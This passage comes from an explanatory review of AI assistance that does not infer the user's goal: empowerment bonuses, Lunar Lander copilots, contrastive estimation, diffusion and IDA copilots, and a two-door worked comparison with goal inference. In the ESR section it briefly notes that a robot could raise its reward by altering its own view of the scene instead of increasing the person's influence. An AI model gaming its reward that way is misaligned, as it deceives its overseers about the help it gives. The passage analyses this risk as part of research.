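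If the noise differs between states, an assistant trained on variance can steer toward the wrong one. Suppose that in one place a wheelchair's joystick reliably selects one of two spots a meter apart. On an icy slope, the same chair slides to a random point up to three meters to either side, whatever the driver does. Empowerment is one bit in the first place and zero on the slope, but the variance of the final position is 0.25 square meters in the first place and 3 on the slope, so the assistant would steer toward the slope. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues raised a similar case, asking whether an assistant trained on variance would have a wheelchair cross a street at a pedestrian crossing, which almost always leads to the other side, or in the middle of traffic, where many outcomes are possible.

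Even without noise, variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment measures how many there are. Two possible end points ten meters apart have a variance of 25 square meters and an empowerment of one bit. A hundred end points spaced evenly over the same distance have a variance of only about 8.5 square meters but an empowerment of 6.6 bits. So variance is only a rough guide to empowerment even where its assumption holds, and Du and colleagues leave a rigorous study of its properties to later work.

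### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

Du and colleagues tested the variance bonus on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags that are in a different place each round. The player can fire a main engine and two side thrusters, and loses the round by crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time. Most people find the game very hard because the craft moves fast and the controls are crude. In the study, the player and a machine fly the same craft.

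The *copilot* is a learned policy that can replace the player's commands. It receives the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation and whether its legs touch the ground, but not the location of the flags. Du and colleagues took the basic design from earlier work, in which the copilot replaces the player's command only when it predicts that another would do better by more than a set margin. They trained one version with a reward for landing between the flags, and another with the same reward plus the bonus. To compute the bonus, the program simulated ten random futures from each state and took the variance of the craft's final positions.

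The first trials used simulated pilots with various handicaps. Du and colleagues trained a copilot of each version with each pilot for 500 rounds, then paired every copilot with every pilot. The table shows how often each pilot landed successfully with the copilot that suited it best. The original pilot, which had no handicap, landed 58.2% of the time on its own.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
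|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no input | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers left and right, never fires the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus most helped the pilot that often took a wrong action. That pilot did worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. The bonus made no real difference to the slow-reacting pilot. These figures probably overstate the benefit of the bonus a little, because Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the best, 0.001, while the version without the bonus had no weight to tune.

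Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each practiced alone for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The order of the copilots varied between players to keep the comparison fair. Both copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with the slow-reacting simulated pilot and kept learning as the person played. A reviewer doubted that 50 rounds could teach a copilot much after 500, so the players may in effect have flown with copilots adapted to the simulated pilot.

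People landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and in 33% with the one that had the bonus (p < 0.0001). The recordings suggest that the bonus helped by leading the copilot to slow the craft and keep it steady, which gave players time to steer toward the flags. The ordinary copilot sometimes let the craft build up too much speed, or swung it left while the player was trying to go right. Nobody had programmed the copilot to stabilize the craft. Du and colleagues contrast this with virtual fixtures and potential fields, for which an engineer has to decide beforehand what kind of steadying the operator needs. The bonus presumably favors slow flight because a craft that is falling fast will hit the ground in much the same place whichever thrusters fire.

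The survey results are more mixed. On a seven-point scale, players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it (p = 0.025). But the survey had seven such questions, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of questions, giving 0.175, so the gain in felt control is no longer significant. The difference in how often players thought the copilot overrode useful commands (4.5 with the bonus, 5.35 without) is not significant either. The one clear result was that players agreed more strongly that the copilot had made parts of the task easier (6.4 with the bonus, 5.55 without, corrected p = 0.007). When asked whether they preferred the copilot with the bonus, players most often answered 7, the strongest agreement, but the average was only 4.9. Some players commented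 that the steadier flight left them with less control over the side thrusters.

Players' sense that they lost sideways control matters because one argument for empowerment is that it keeps the person in charge, and this copilot makes the craft more controllable by overruling some of the player's commands. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the player's empowerment and the copilot's are coupled here. The bonus measures how far random thrusts could move the craft, so it is the same for a quick player as for a slow one.

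When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The bonus rewards having a variety of reachable positions, and a craft that has landed can't go anywhere else. One reviewer expected this from the formula alone, because random futures from a point close to the landing site would mostly end at the site and so have little variance. At a weight of 0.001, the reward for landing was strong enough to overcome the problem. A designer who didn't know the player's goal would have no such reward to balance against the bonus.

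The landing reward also limits what the study shows about helping without knowing the goal. Both copilots earned points for landing between the flags and kept a memory of the player's last 20 inputs, so both could learn to infer the player's destination from those inputs. A reviewer said this looked like a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance, which the paper lists as future work. The baseline was the same copilot without the controllability bonus, and it had no goal set, no belief over goals and no hindsight optimization. The study is therefore good evidence that the bonus improves a copilot that is already rewarded for landing, but it doesn't show that empowerment works better than goal inference on a shared craft.

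### Empowerment as the person actually behaves

The original definition gives a person credit for everything they could do with perfect use of their actions. A door that opens after a sequence of twelve exact movements adds to their empowerment even if they could never carry out the sequence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* objects that channel capacity ignores such limits, and proposes to measure people's power by their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Myers and colleagues stay closer to the original. They drop the maximum and compute the mutual information for the way the person really behaves, which they call *effective empowerment*:

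effective empowerment = E[Σ_t γᵗ I(*a*_t; *s*⁺ | *s*_t)]

E is the average over the ways events may unfold with this person and this assistant. *a*_t is the person's action at time *t*, *s*_t is the state at that time, and *s*⁺ is the state at a random later moment. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the assistant looks. When γ is 0.9, the later moment is ten steps away on average. Because of the sum, the assistant also gets credit for bringing the person to states where their actions will matter later.

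For a wheelchair driver who turns left as often as right, one action at the T-junction still carries one bit. For someone who turns left nine times out of ten it carries 0.47 bits, and for someone who always turns left it carries none. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment therefore puts little effort into passages the person rarely uses. Myers and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it directs help toward states the person wants to reach instead of toward all states. But the measure is also zero for someone whose actions are all predictable from the situation, however much they can accomplish. The assistant can only learn from variation in what the person does, such as heading for different places on different days.

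*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and attributes more effective empowerment to the agent with the key, even if it chooses to stay. This example fits the original definition better than the formula above, under which a key adds nothing if its owner never uses it.

### Learning the measure from experience

Computing effective empowerment directly would require the probability of every later state, with and without knowledge of the person's action. That is out of the question when the state is, say, a camera image. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks that turn situations into *representations*, lists of numbers, and estimate the probabilities from how well these lists match. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), has three:

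- φ(*s*, *a*_R, *a*_H) represents the current state together with the robot's action and the person's action.
- φ′(*s*, *a*_R) represents the current state and the robot's action, without the person's.
- ψ(*s*⁺) represents a later state.

The program compares two lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, which gives their *inner product*. To train the networks, it takes a batch of recorded moments and, for each, a state that followed it. It then adjusts the networks so that each moment's φ has a high inner product with the ψ of its own later state and a low one with the ψ of the other moments' later states. It does the same for φ′. This is called *contrastive learning* because the networks learn by distinguishing true pairs from false ones.

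With enough training, and apart from a constant, the inner products approach the logarithms of two ratios:

φ · ψ ≈ log [P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*_R, *a*_H) / P(*s*⁺)]

φ′ · ψ ≈ log [P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*_R) / P(*s*⁺)]

The numerators are the probability of the later state given what each representation contains, and P(*s*⁺) is how common that state is overall. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(*s*⁺) and leaves the reward for the robot:

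*r* = (φ − φ′) · ψ ≈ log [P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*_R, *a*_H) / P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*_R)]

The reward measures how much more probable the later state becomes once the person's action is known, and its average is the mutual information between the two. Suppose someone reaches the garden in 40% of cases overall, but in 80% of the cases in which they have just stepped left. When they step left and reach the garden, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.4), or one bit. If a box blocks the way left, stepping left doesn't change the probability of reaching the garden, so the reward is zero. The robot can get more reward by moving the box, even though its program doesn't represent the garden as a goal.

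During training, the assistant and the person act together while the program stores what happens. The program then updates the three representations from the stored records, uses them to compute rewards, and improves the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning. This loop repeats with the new policy until the policy stops changing. The program has to update the representations each time because a new policy changes what the person's actions can achieve.

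Myers and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. An assistant that took whichever action was most empowering at that moment did far worse than one that planned ahead. That makes sense if a box has to move several times before it is out of the way. Leaving the robot's own action out of φ and φ′ also hurt performance, mostly on grids with many boxes. Myers and colleagues suspect that the networks are worse at distinguishing true later states from false ones without it. In simulation, the full method outperformed the variance bonus on crowded grids and in a cooking game.

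The method needs no goal set, reward model or simulator, but it does need the person's action at each step, *a*_H, as an input to φ. On a shared arm this is easy to get, because the joystick records every push. In a kitchen, the system would have to infer from camera images whether someone was reaching for a pan or leaning on the counter. Myers and colleagues name this as one of the main limitations and leave the automatic inference of such actions to future work.

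The assistant also learns by trial and error with the person present. Its policy is random early in training, which is harmless on a simulated grid but would be hard to accept from a robot arm holding a fork near someone's face. The formulas assume that the person and the robot perceive the same state. If the robot can limit what it observes, it might raise its reward by changing its own view of the scene rather than increasing the person's influence over it. All the people in these experiments were simulated. A real person gets tired, adapts to the robot and may behave differently next week, and each of these changes would alter the quantity the robot is trying to increase.

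## Methods that keep no list of goals but still learn from the user's inputs

A system without a set of candidate goals can still use the person's actions as evidence, as the copilots in the Lunar Lander study could. Du and colleagues write that reinforcement learning implicitly tries to infer the goal in this setting, which they consider very hard. In reply to a reviewer, they agreed that a copilot that receives recent actions will try to infer the landing site. They added that it needs no explicit set of candidate goals to do so, and may only track a simpler internal quantity that raises the success rate.

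*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* describes copilots in general as inferring the user's goal implicitly. This description fits some copilots better than others, because a copilot can get information about goals from the training reward, recordings of experts, or the user's commands.

### Overriding only the worst commands

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed the copilot that Du and colleagues later extended. They wanted to drop three things that hindsight optimization normally requires: a goal set, a user model and a model of how the robot moves. Their copilot treats the user's command as one more sensor reading. A neural network receives the command together with the state and estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after each possible action. (Here a higher *Q* is better, whereas in hindsight optimization *Q* was a cost.)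 An action is acceptable if

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_min ≥ (1 − τ)(*Q*_max − *Q*_min)

where *Q*_max and *Q*_min are the values of the best and worst actions, and τ, between 0 and 1, is the copilot's tolerance. The copilot executes the acceptable action closest to the user's command, so an acceptable command goes through unchanged.

Suppose the best action is worth 10, the worst is worth 0 and the tolerance is 0.6, so the cutoff is 4. The copilot leaves a command worth 5 unchanged, although better ones exist. If the player thrusts left with the main engine off and this is worth only 3, the copilot might keep the left thrust and switch the engine on. Reddy and colleagues chose this rule over always executing the best action because people steer by watching what their commands do, and they steer worse if the machine keeps overriding those commands.

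Information about the goal enters through the reward. One part of the reward is the same for every goal, such as a penalty for speed and tilt. The other part comes from the user, who might press a button to report success or failure. The copilot never receives the position of the landing site during flight, so its only information about the goal is the user's current command. Reddy and colleagues note that earlier commands should help too, but a copilot without memory worked better on their tasks. They still expect inferring intent to require memory in general.

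Results for one of their simulated pilots are good evidence that the copilot learns to interpret commands. This pilot fires the side thrusters toward the landing site and never uses the main engine. It landed in 46% of rounds with a copilot that had trained with it, but in at most 10% with copilots that had trained with other pilots or alone. The choice of copilot made little difference for a pilot that reacts slowly, which landed in 31% of rounds with a copilot that had trained with it and 29% with one that had trained alone. The slow pilot presumably navigates on its own and mainly needs protection from its mistakes.

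Reddy and colleagues also built a version that infers the most likely goal by Bayes' rule and passes it to the copilot in place of the raw command. This version outperformed the one that used raw commands when the set of possible goals was known and the user model was roughly correct. They recommend using such a user model whenever one is available.

Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot that used raw commands. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. With its help, they also landed more often than the copilot did by itself, but they crashed more often too. Some found the copilot inconsistent, or thought it put too much emphasis on steadying the craft, which slowed the descent.

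In a small test with a real drone, users and the copilot divided the work more clearly. Four people had to land the drone on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film, and the user could set the camera angle directly. People tended to turn the drone toward the object first and then leave the flying to the copilot. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants.

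### Adding a small correction

A *residual* copilot adds a correction to whatever the user commands. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, train it to solve

minimize E‖*a*_correction‖ subject to E[total general reward] > *d*

where ‖*a*_correction‖ is the size of the correction and *d* is a threshold that the designer sets. The general reward covers only what matters for every goal, such as not crashing. Minimizing the correction is essential, because a copilot could otherwise avoid every collision by canceling the driver's commands and keeping the car still. During training, the program gives the reward more weight while it is below the threshold and less once it is above.

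This reward contains no information about the goal. The user alone decides where to go and can invent a new goal on the way, such as pulling into a parking space. The same copilot helped people land a spacecraft and fly it to a point in the air. Schaff and Walter train the copilot with simulated users because reinforcement learning needs more practice than a person could supply. If the simulated users behave differently from real ones, the copilot may learn corrections that don't suit the people it later assists.

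In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a copilot in a simulator to help a person steer a real robot arm. They record less than five minutes of a person steering the arm and use the recording to tune the simulator and build a simulated user. At each moment, the simulated user picks a recorded command close to the current one and replays the short sequence that followed it, with small random disturbances. The copilot then runs on the real arm without further training.

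The tasks were to push a peg into a hole, fit a gear between others and thread a nut onto a bolt, with gaps of less than a millimeter. In simulation, the copilot raised the replayed user's average progress from 16% to 81% on the nut and from 85% to 99% on the peg. It slightly hindered a near-expert simulated pilot, whose progress on the peg fell from 99% to 93%.

Sha and colleagues also recruited 12 novices for the gear and peg tasks and four experienced operators for the nut task. The copilot improved success on the nut task by up to 30%, generally reduced the time taken and lowered the effort people reported. On the peg task, it held the gripper centered above the peg and let the person decide when to grasp.

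This copilot is built with much more information about the goal than Schaff and Walter's. Its reward includes a success signal for the specific task, and even the "general" terms favor an upright gripper aligned with the axis of assembly. The study shows that a residual copilot can supply precision that people lack, but its users had little freedom to pursue a different goal. Like Javdani and colleagues, Sha and colleagues assume that people steer the same way with help as without it, though they expect real users to adapt.

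### Pulling a command toward what experts do

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, train their copilot without a reward. They use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise step by step. They train it on recorded actions of an expert program that pursued many different goals. They delete the goals from the recordings, so the model learns what the expert does in each state without learning which goal it was pursuing.

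To correct a command, the copilot first adds noise to it:

noisy command = √*k* × command + √(1 − *k*) × random noise

As the copilot adds noise to the command, the number *k* falls from 1 (no noise) toward 0 (only noise). The copilot stops partway and uses the model to remove the noise, which moves the command toward something an expert might have done.

Suppose experts in some state push the fork fully left (−1) for the melon or fully right (+1) for the grape, equally often. The user pushes weakly left, at −0.3. If *k* is 0.98, an ideal model turns this into a push to the right about 2% of the time. The error rises to 19% if *k* is 0.9 and to 41% if *k* is 0.5. A lower *k* means more noise, which makes the result more like an expert's action but removes more of the evidence about what the user wants. In a simulated task with a goal on each side, the copilot with the most noise sent the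 user left and right equally often, although the user always wanted to go left.

Yoneda and colleagues assume that the recordings include the kind of behavior the user wants. The user's current command then determines which of the experts' options the copilot follows. Without a command, the copilot may still pursue one of the recorded goals. When a simulated pilot gave no input, the copilot pushed a block into the intended zone in 41% of rounds and ran out of time in 7%, so it pushed the block into the wrong zone in about half.

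The copilot still helped real users. In a test with 17 people, it raised the rate of successful landings in Lunar Lander from 1.8% to 32.4%. In another test, 14 people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. The copilot raised their success rate from 89% to 100% and shortened the average trial from 209 steps to 144.

### Stepping in only when every goal would benefit

The diffusion copilot changes good commands as well as bad ones. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, keep the copilot but add a test that decides when it may act. IDA stands for interventional diffusion assistance. The test uses an expert program that has learned the task with the goal visible, and can therefore estimate *Q*(*s*, *a* | *g*), the value of an action in state *s* if the goal is *g* and the expert takes over afterwards. For the copilot's action *a*_c and the pilot's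 action *a*_p, the system computes

*A* = (1/*N*) Σ_g sign[*Q*(*s*, *a*_c | *g*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*_p | *g*)]

where *N* is the number of possible goals. The sign is +1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse. The system executes the copilot's action if *A* = 1, and the pilot's action otherwise. For a continuous range of goals, an integral replaces the sum. The copilot therefore steps in only if its action is better for every possible goal.

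Suppose a melon, a carrot and a grape lie ahead of the fork. If the user jerks the fork backward and the copilot proposes moving forward, the proposal is better for reaching all three, so *A* is 1 and the fork moves forward. If the user pushes right toward the grape and the copilot proposes straight ahead, the proposal is better for the melon and carrot but worse for the grape. *A* is then 1/3, and the fork follows the user's command. It would do so even if every earlier push had pointed to the melon, because the rule weights all goals equally and does not estimate which one the user wants.

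McMahan and colleagues call the rule goal-agnostic, but applying it requires considering a range of goals. They also say that their copilot implicitly infers the goal from the pilot's actions. Goal information therefore enters the system through the expert recordings, the expert's values and the goals over which the system compares actions.

McMahan and colleagues suggest using "faux" goals, positions the robot could reach next, when the designer doesn't know the real goals. They tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to touch targets anywhere within reach. A pilot that made frequent random errors hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 with IDA and 2.9 with IDA using faux goals. It hit none when the diffusion copilot acted all the time, perhaps because the copilot couldn't infer the target's exact position. Faux goals slightly lowered an expert pilot's rate, from 18.8 to 18.0.

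Eight people then played Lunar Lander under three conditions, without being told which was which.

| Condition | Landed between the flags | Landed elsewhere | Crashed or flew off the screen | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion copilot | 68.2% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

The diffusion copilot prevented the most crashes, but one in seven rounds with it ended with a landing in the wrong place. IDA avoided those landings by leaving the player's command alone whenever that command was the better choice for some goal. Players also rated IDA easier than the diffusion copilot and felt their inputs mattered more with IDA.

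McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA does at least as well as the pilot if the pilot is nearly optimal, and at least as well as the copilot if the pilot is very poor. They conclude that IDA does not degrade human performance, but their proof does not cover pilots between these extremes, where most users fall. IDA also scores each action as if an expert would fly the craft afterwards, but a novice may not be able to recover from a position that an expert could.

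### Writing only the predictable code

*Empower*, a method for training programming assistants, looks for moments when the user has no real choice to make. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, start from programs that people have written. They cut each program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation for which

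−log₂ P(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η

A token is a word or part of a word, and η is a threshold in bits. If η is 3, the whole continuation must have a probability above 1/8. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The first three together have a probability of about 0.5, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 0.1, so the training example stops after the third. The fourth token probably marks a decision, which the assistant should leave to the programmer.

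The method is linked to empowerment because predictable typing carries little information about the finished program. If the assistant does that typing, the programmer's next action is more likely to matter. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues say the method doesn't try to infer the programmer's goal. It does predict what the programmer will write next from the text so far, so it still reflects what people usually want.

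### Switching between the two approaches

A system could also combine both methods, inferring the goal when it is confident about it and preserving the person's options otherwise. Some working systems already switch modes in simpler ways. The copilot that Reddy and colleagues built sets its tolerance to zero when the player presses no keys, so it flies alone until the player presses one. The robot in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* infers the goal from a changing list proposed by a language model. When the user's inputs fit none of the proposals, the robot hands back full control and does nothing to widen the user's options.

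As future work, McMahan and colleagues suggest weighting each goal in their test by its estimated probability, or dropping the unlikely goals. This would let the copilot help more often as evidence accumulates, but a wrong estimate could remove the goal that would have protected the user's command.

Du and colleagues propose switching to empowerment when goal inference gets stuck. In their grid simulation, the robot that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the cell the person wanted to reach. The person then waited beside it and gave no further evidence, so the robot never corrected its mistake. A robot that maximized empowerment would have moved the block away, because the block limited where the person could go. They present this as a direction for hybrid methods but did not build one.

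A system that switches between preserving options and helping the user reach a likely goal needs a test for when to switch. It could use the entropy of its belief about the goal. With the three bites, the entropy is 1.58 bits at the start, 1.38 after one left push and 0.97 after two, so a system with a threshold of one bit would preserve options until the second push and then help the user reach the melon. But this test would miss some of the failures that Du and colleagues want to fix. When a robot is confident about the wrong cell, the entropy is low and stays low while the person stands still, so the robot would also have to detect that the person has stopped making progress.

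## What each method assumes about which goals are likely

A system that infers goals must state its assumptions about them explicitly, because Bayes' rule requires a prior. Goal-agnostic assistance has no explicit prior, and Du and colleagues claim that their agents learn to help without any prior assumptions about what the person wants. But a robot that can help in only one way at a time still favors some goals over others. Working through a small decision under both methods shows which ones.

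### Two doors

A person stands in a hall with two closed doors that only a robot can open. Door L leads to one place and door R to four. The robot can open one door now and the other later. The person needs 2 steps to reach a place behind the door that opens first, and 6 to reach a place behind the other. They can also stay in the hall.

With R open, the person can end up in five places (counting the hall), so their empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. With L open, they can end up in only two, which gives 1 bit. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore opens R.

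A robot that infers goals averages the cost-to-go over its belief. If *b* is the probability that the goal is behind L, the expected number of steps is

L first: 2*b* + 6(1 − *b*) = 6 − 4*b*

R first: 6*b* + 2(1 − *b*) = 2 + 4*b*

L has the lower expected cost once *b* exceeds one half. If the belief is uniform over the five places behind the doors, *b* is 0.2. Suppose the person makes two moves toward L before the robot reaches the doors, and that under the user model each such move has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is behind L and 0.2 if it is behind R.

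| Moves toward L so far | Belief in L | Expected steps, L first | Expected steps, R first | Inferring robot | Empowering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 2.8 | R | R |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | tie | R |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 | L | R |

The two robots behave the same way before the person moves but differently afterwards. In this example, the empowering robot therefore behaves like an inferring robot that starts by treating every goal as equally likely and never updates that belief.

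The difference in performance between the two methods depends on how evenly the person's real preferences are spread across the goals. If all five goals are equally likely and the user model is right, an inferring robot that updates its belief from two moves gets the person to their goal in 2.4 steps on average, compared with 2.8 for an empowering robot that always opens R. If the person wants the place behind L 80% of the time, but the inferring robot still starts by treating all goals as equally likely, the averages are 3.2 and 5.2. The inferring robot can partly correct its bad starting belief using evidence from the moves, which the empowering robot has no way to use here.

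The designer's choice of horizon is also an assumption about goals, because it sets how soon a goal must be reachable to count. The figures of 1 and 2.32 bits cover only the places behind the door that opens first. If the horizon is 6 steps or more and the calculation includes the robot opening the second door later, the person can reach all six places whichever door opens first, so the empowering robot has no preference. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object that the choice of horizon in empowerment is arbitrary.

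### When the choice is final

Now suppose the robot can only ever open one door. A goal behind the other door has an infinite cost-to-go, so both averages are infinite and the inferring robot can't choose between the doors. The designer has to assign failure a finite cost, say 50 steps. The threshold is still one half, since the cost of failure is the same whichever door the goal is behind. With a belief of 0.8 in L, opening L has an expected cost of 11.6 and opening R one of 40.4.

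The empowering robot still opens R, because opening R gives 2.32 bits and opening L gives 1. When the robot could open L later, this choice delayed a person who wanted L by four steps. Now that it can't, that person can't reach their goal, and a longer horizon doesn't help.

The inferring robot can also do harm here if it acts too early. At the flat belief, opening R right away would shut out one person in five. Suppose it may wait instead, at a cost of one step. Hindsight optimization treats the goal as known from the next step on, so it values waiting at 1 + 2 = 3 steps, far below the 11.6 for opening R. It keeps waiting until the probability of one door exceeds 0.979, which takes two moves toward R or four toward L. (When the robot could still open the second door later, waiting also cost 3 but opening R cost only 2.8, so there was no reason to wait.)

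This caution is a side effect of an optimistic assumption. If the person stops between the doors and waits for the robot, the robot's belief about the goal doesn't change, so the robot waits too. A robot that maximizes empowerment step by step avoids this problem, because the person has zero bits of empowerment while both doors are closed.

### Why a flat belief is not quite the same thing

The two rules coincide exactly under narrow conditions. Suppose each action has only one possible outcome, and the cost is 0 if the goal can be reached by a deadline and 1 if it can't. With *N* equally likely goals, *k* of which can be reached in time, the average cost is 1 − *k*/*N*. Minimizing this cost also maximizes log₂ *k*, which is the empowerment.

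But the harm from a wrong choice is usually a matter of degree. In the case where both doors can open eventually, suppose L sticks, so the place behind it takes 30 steps to reach if the robot opens R first. With all five goals equally likely, reaching the goal now takes an average of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 steps if the robot opens R first, and still 5.2 if it opens L first. The inferring robot opens L before the person has moved, because a long delay for one goal outweighs short delays for four. The empowering robot opens R, because the number of places reachable within a short horizon hasn't changed.

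The logarithm matters when the outcomes of the robot's actions are uncertain. Suppose one action is sure to leave four places within reach, and another leaves one or nine with equal probability. The second leaves five on average, so a robot that infers goals, with a flat belief and the all-or-nothing cost, would prefer it. A robot that maximizes empowerment would prefer the first, which is worth 2 bits, while the second averages 1.58. Maximizing empowerment therefore penalizes leaving someone with few options more heavily, which a designer may or may not want.

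Empowerment also depends only on where the person can be when the horizon ends. For example, one building might have two rooms that each lead to a different garden, while another has two rooms that each lead to both gardens. In both buildings, the person can reach two positions after one step and two after the next, so empowerment is the same, but only the second building lets them combine any room with any garden. Turner and colleagues give a case with this structure.

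Turner and colleagues propose a different measure, which they call POWER. It is roughly the reward an agent could obtain by acting optimally, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They developed it to study whether artificial agents tend to seek power for themselves, but it can also be calculated for a person at the doors. Suppose the goal is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the choice of door is final. If all five places are equally likely to be the goal, the average is 0.2 with L open and 0.8 with R open. If the place behind L has a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.8 with L open and 0.2 with R open. Turner and colleagues point out that some distributions even give the most POWER to a dead end.

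*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes a similar measure, inspired by the "capability approach" to welfare, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Both measures require someone to decide which possible goals count and how much, but at least others can inspect that decision.

### Habits enter, but not as a belief

Effective empowerment uses the person's real behavior, so it depends on what they want. A remark in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* obscures this by equating mutual information with the distance between the average distribution of later states and the furthest distribution that any action can produce. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution departs from another. On this reading, the measure is the size of the set of futures open to the person,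 regardless of how they usually behave.

That equation does not hold in general, because mutual information is the average divergence, weighted by how often the person takes each action. For the wheelchair driver who turns left nine times out of ten, a left turn diverges from the average by 0.15 bits and a right turn by 3.32. The mutual information is therefore 0.47 bits, whereas the remark would give 3.32. The two agree if the driver turns each way equally often, because both divergences are then 1 bit.

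*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), whose results the remark builds on, proves when the equation holds. If the action probabilities maximize mutual information, every action in use has the same divergence, and no available action has a larger one. The original definition of empowerment uses these probabilities, but people in general have no reason to choose their actions to be maximally informative. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) warns of a related problem, in which many actions with the same outcome distort mutual information computed from equally likely actions. If 99 of 100 actions lead to one place and the last leads to another, choosing uniformly gives 0.08 bits, but the maximum is 1 bit.

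The mistake doesn't affect the learning method, which estimates the average, but it does affect what the assistant ends up favoring. Suppose someone wants the place behind L on 80% of days and each of the four places behind R on 5%, and stays in the hall if the door they need is shut. Suppose also that we treat their choice of where to go as a single action and look only at where they end up that day.

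- If the robot always opens L, they go through on 80% of days and stay in the hall on 20%. That carries 0.72 bits.
- If it always opens R, they stay in the hall on 80% of days and go to each of the four places on 5%. That carries 1.12 bits.

The measure scores R higher, although the person then gets what they want on only one day in five. It takes their habits into account, but it rewards variety, which comes from the rare destinations. A robot that opened the right door every day would also score 1.12 bits. Mutual information depends only on the fact that one outcome occurs on 80% of days and four others on 5% each, whether the common outcome is arriving or being stuck in the hall. In discussing assistants that empower people, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) highlights that some measures have this property and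 stay the same when one relabels which outcome serves which goal.

An assistant trained over a longer period may still learn to follow the person. Under the original definition, a robot that opens whichever door the person walks toward leaves six places within their control, worth 2.58 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for always opening R. In the cooking game, Myers and colleagues' assistant waits for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot, then adds one to the same pot, even though another pot is nearly full. So an assistant can learn to respond to a person's choices without keeping a belief about their goal, although the cooking example is a single illustrated episode with a simulated cook.

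### What the theorem promises

If empowerment is to justify itself as a form of help, it has to make people better at getting what they want. Myers and colleagues offer what they believe is the first formal link between the two. Their Theorem 3.1 is

√𝓔 ≤ (β/*e*) *J*

𝓔 is the effective empowerment, here conditioned on the whole history of states and actions. *J* is the discounted reward that the person obtains, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. The constant *e* is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. The theorem has four conditions:

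- Rewards are spread uniformly over states. Apart from a shift and a scale factor, each reward function divides a fixed total among the states, and every way of dividing it is equally likely.
- Every state is reachable with some positive probability from the starting state.
- The horizon is long, meaning that the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The theorem doesn't say how close.
- The person is noisily rational, much as in the maximum-entropy user model, with β multiplying the expected rewards.

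The first condition is a flat belief, meaning that no state is worth more than another on average, before or after the robot has watched the person. Myers and colleagues note that their argument also works for some other distributions, but that in general it needs a correction term that favors the states people are more likely to want. To supply that term, a designer would have to learn something about people's goals.

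The proof uses the fact that, over a long enough horizon, one action has almost no direct effect on where the person will be. Only the goal still connects the two, because it shapes both the action and where the person later spends time. An action therefore can't reveal more about the distant future than it reveals about the goal. A noisily rational person's actions reveal much about the goal only if the person values some actions clearly more than others.

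The published proof of that last step has a gap. One lemma bounds how much information an action can give about the goal, using the largest possible difference in value between actions, but the next lemma uses the average value instead. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, each making a different action worth 1 and the other worth 0, and β is 1. The person's choice then gives 0.16 bits of information about the goal, but the formula with the average value allows at most 0.10. The theorem may still be true, but the proof as written doesn't establish it.

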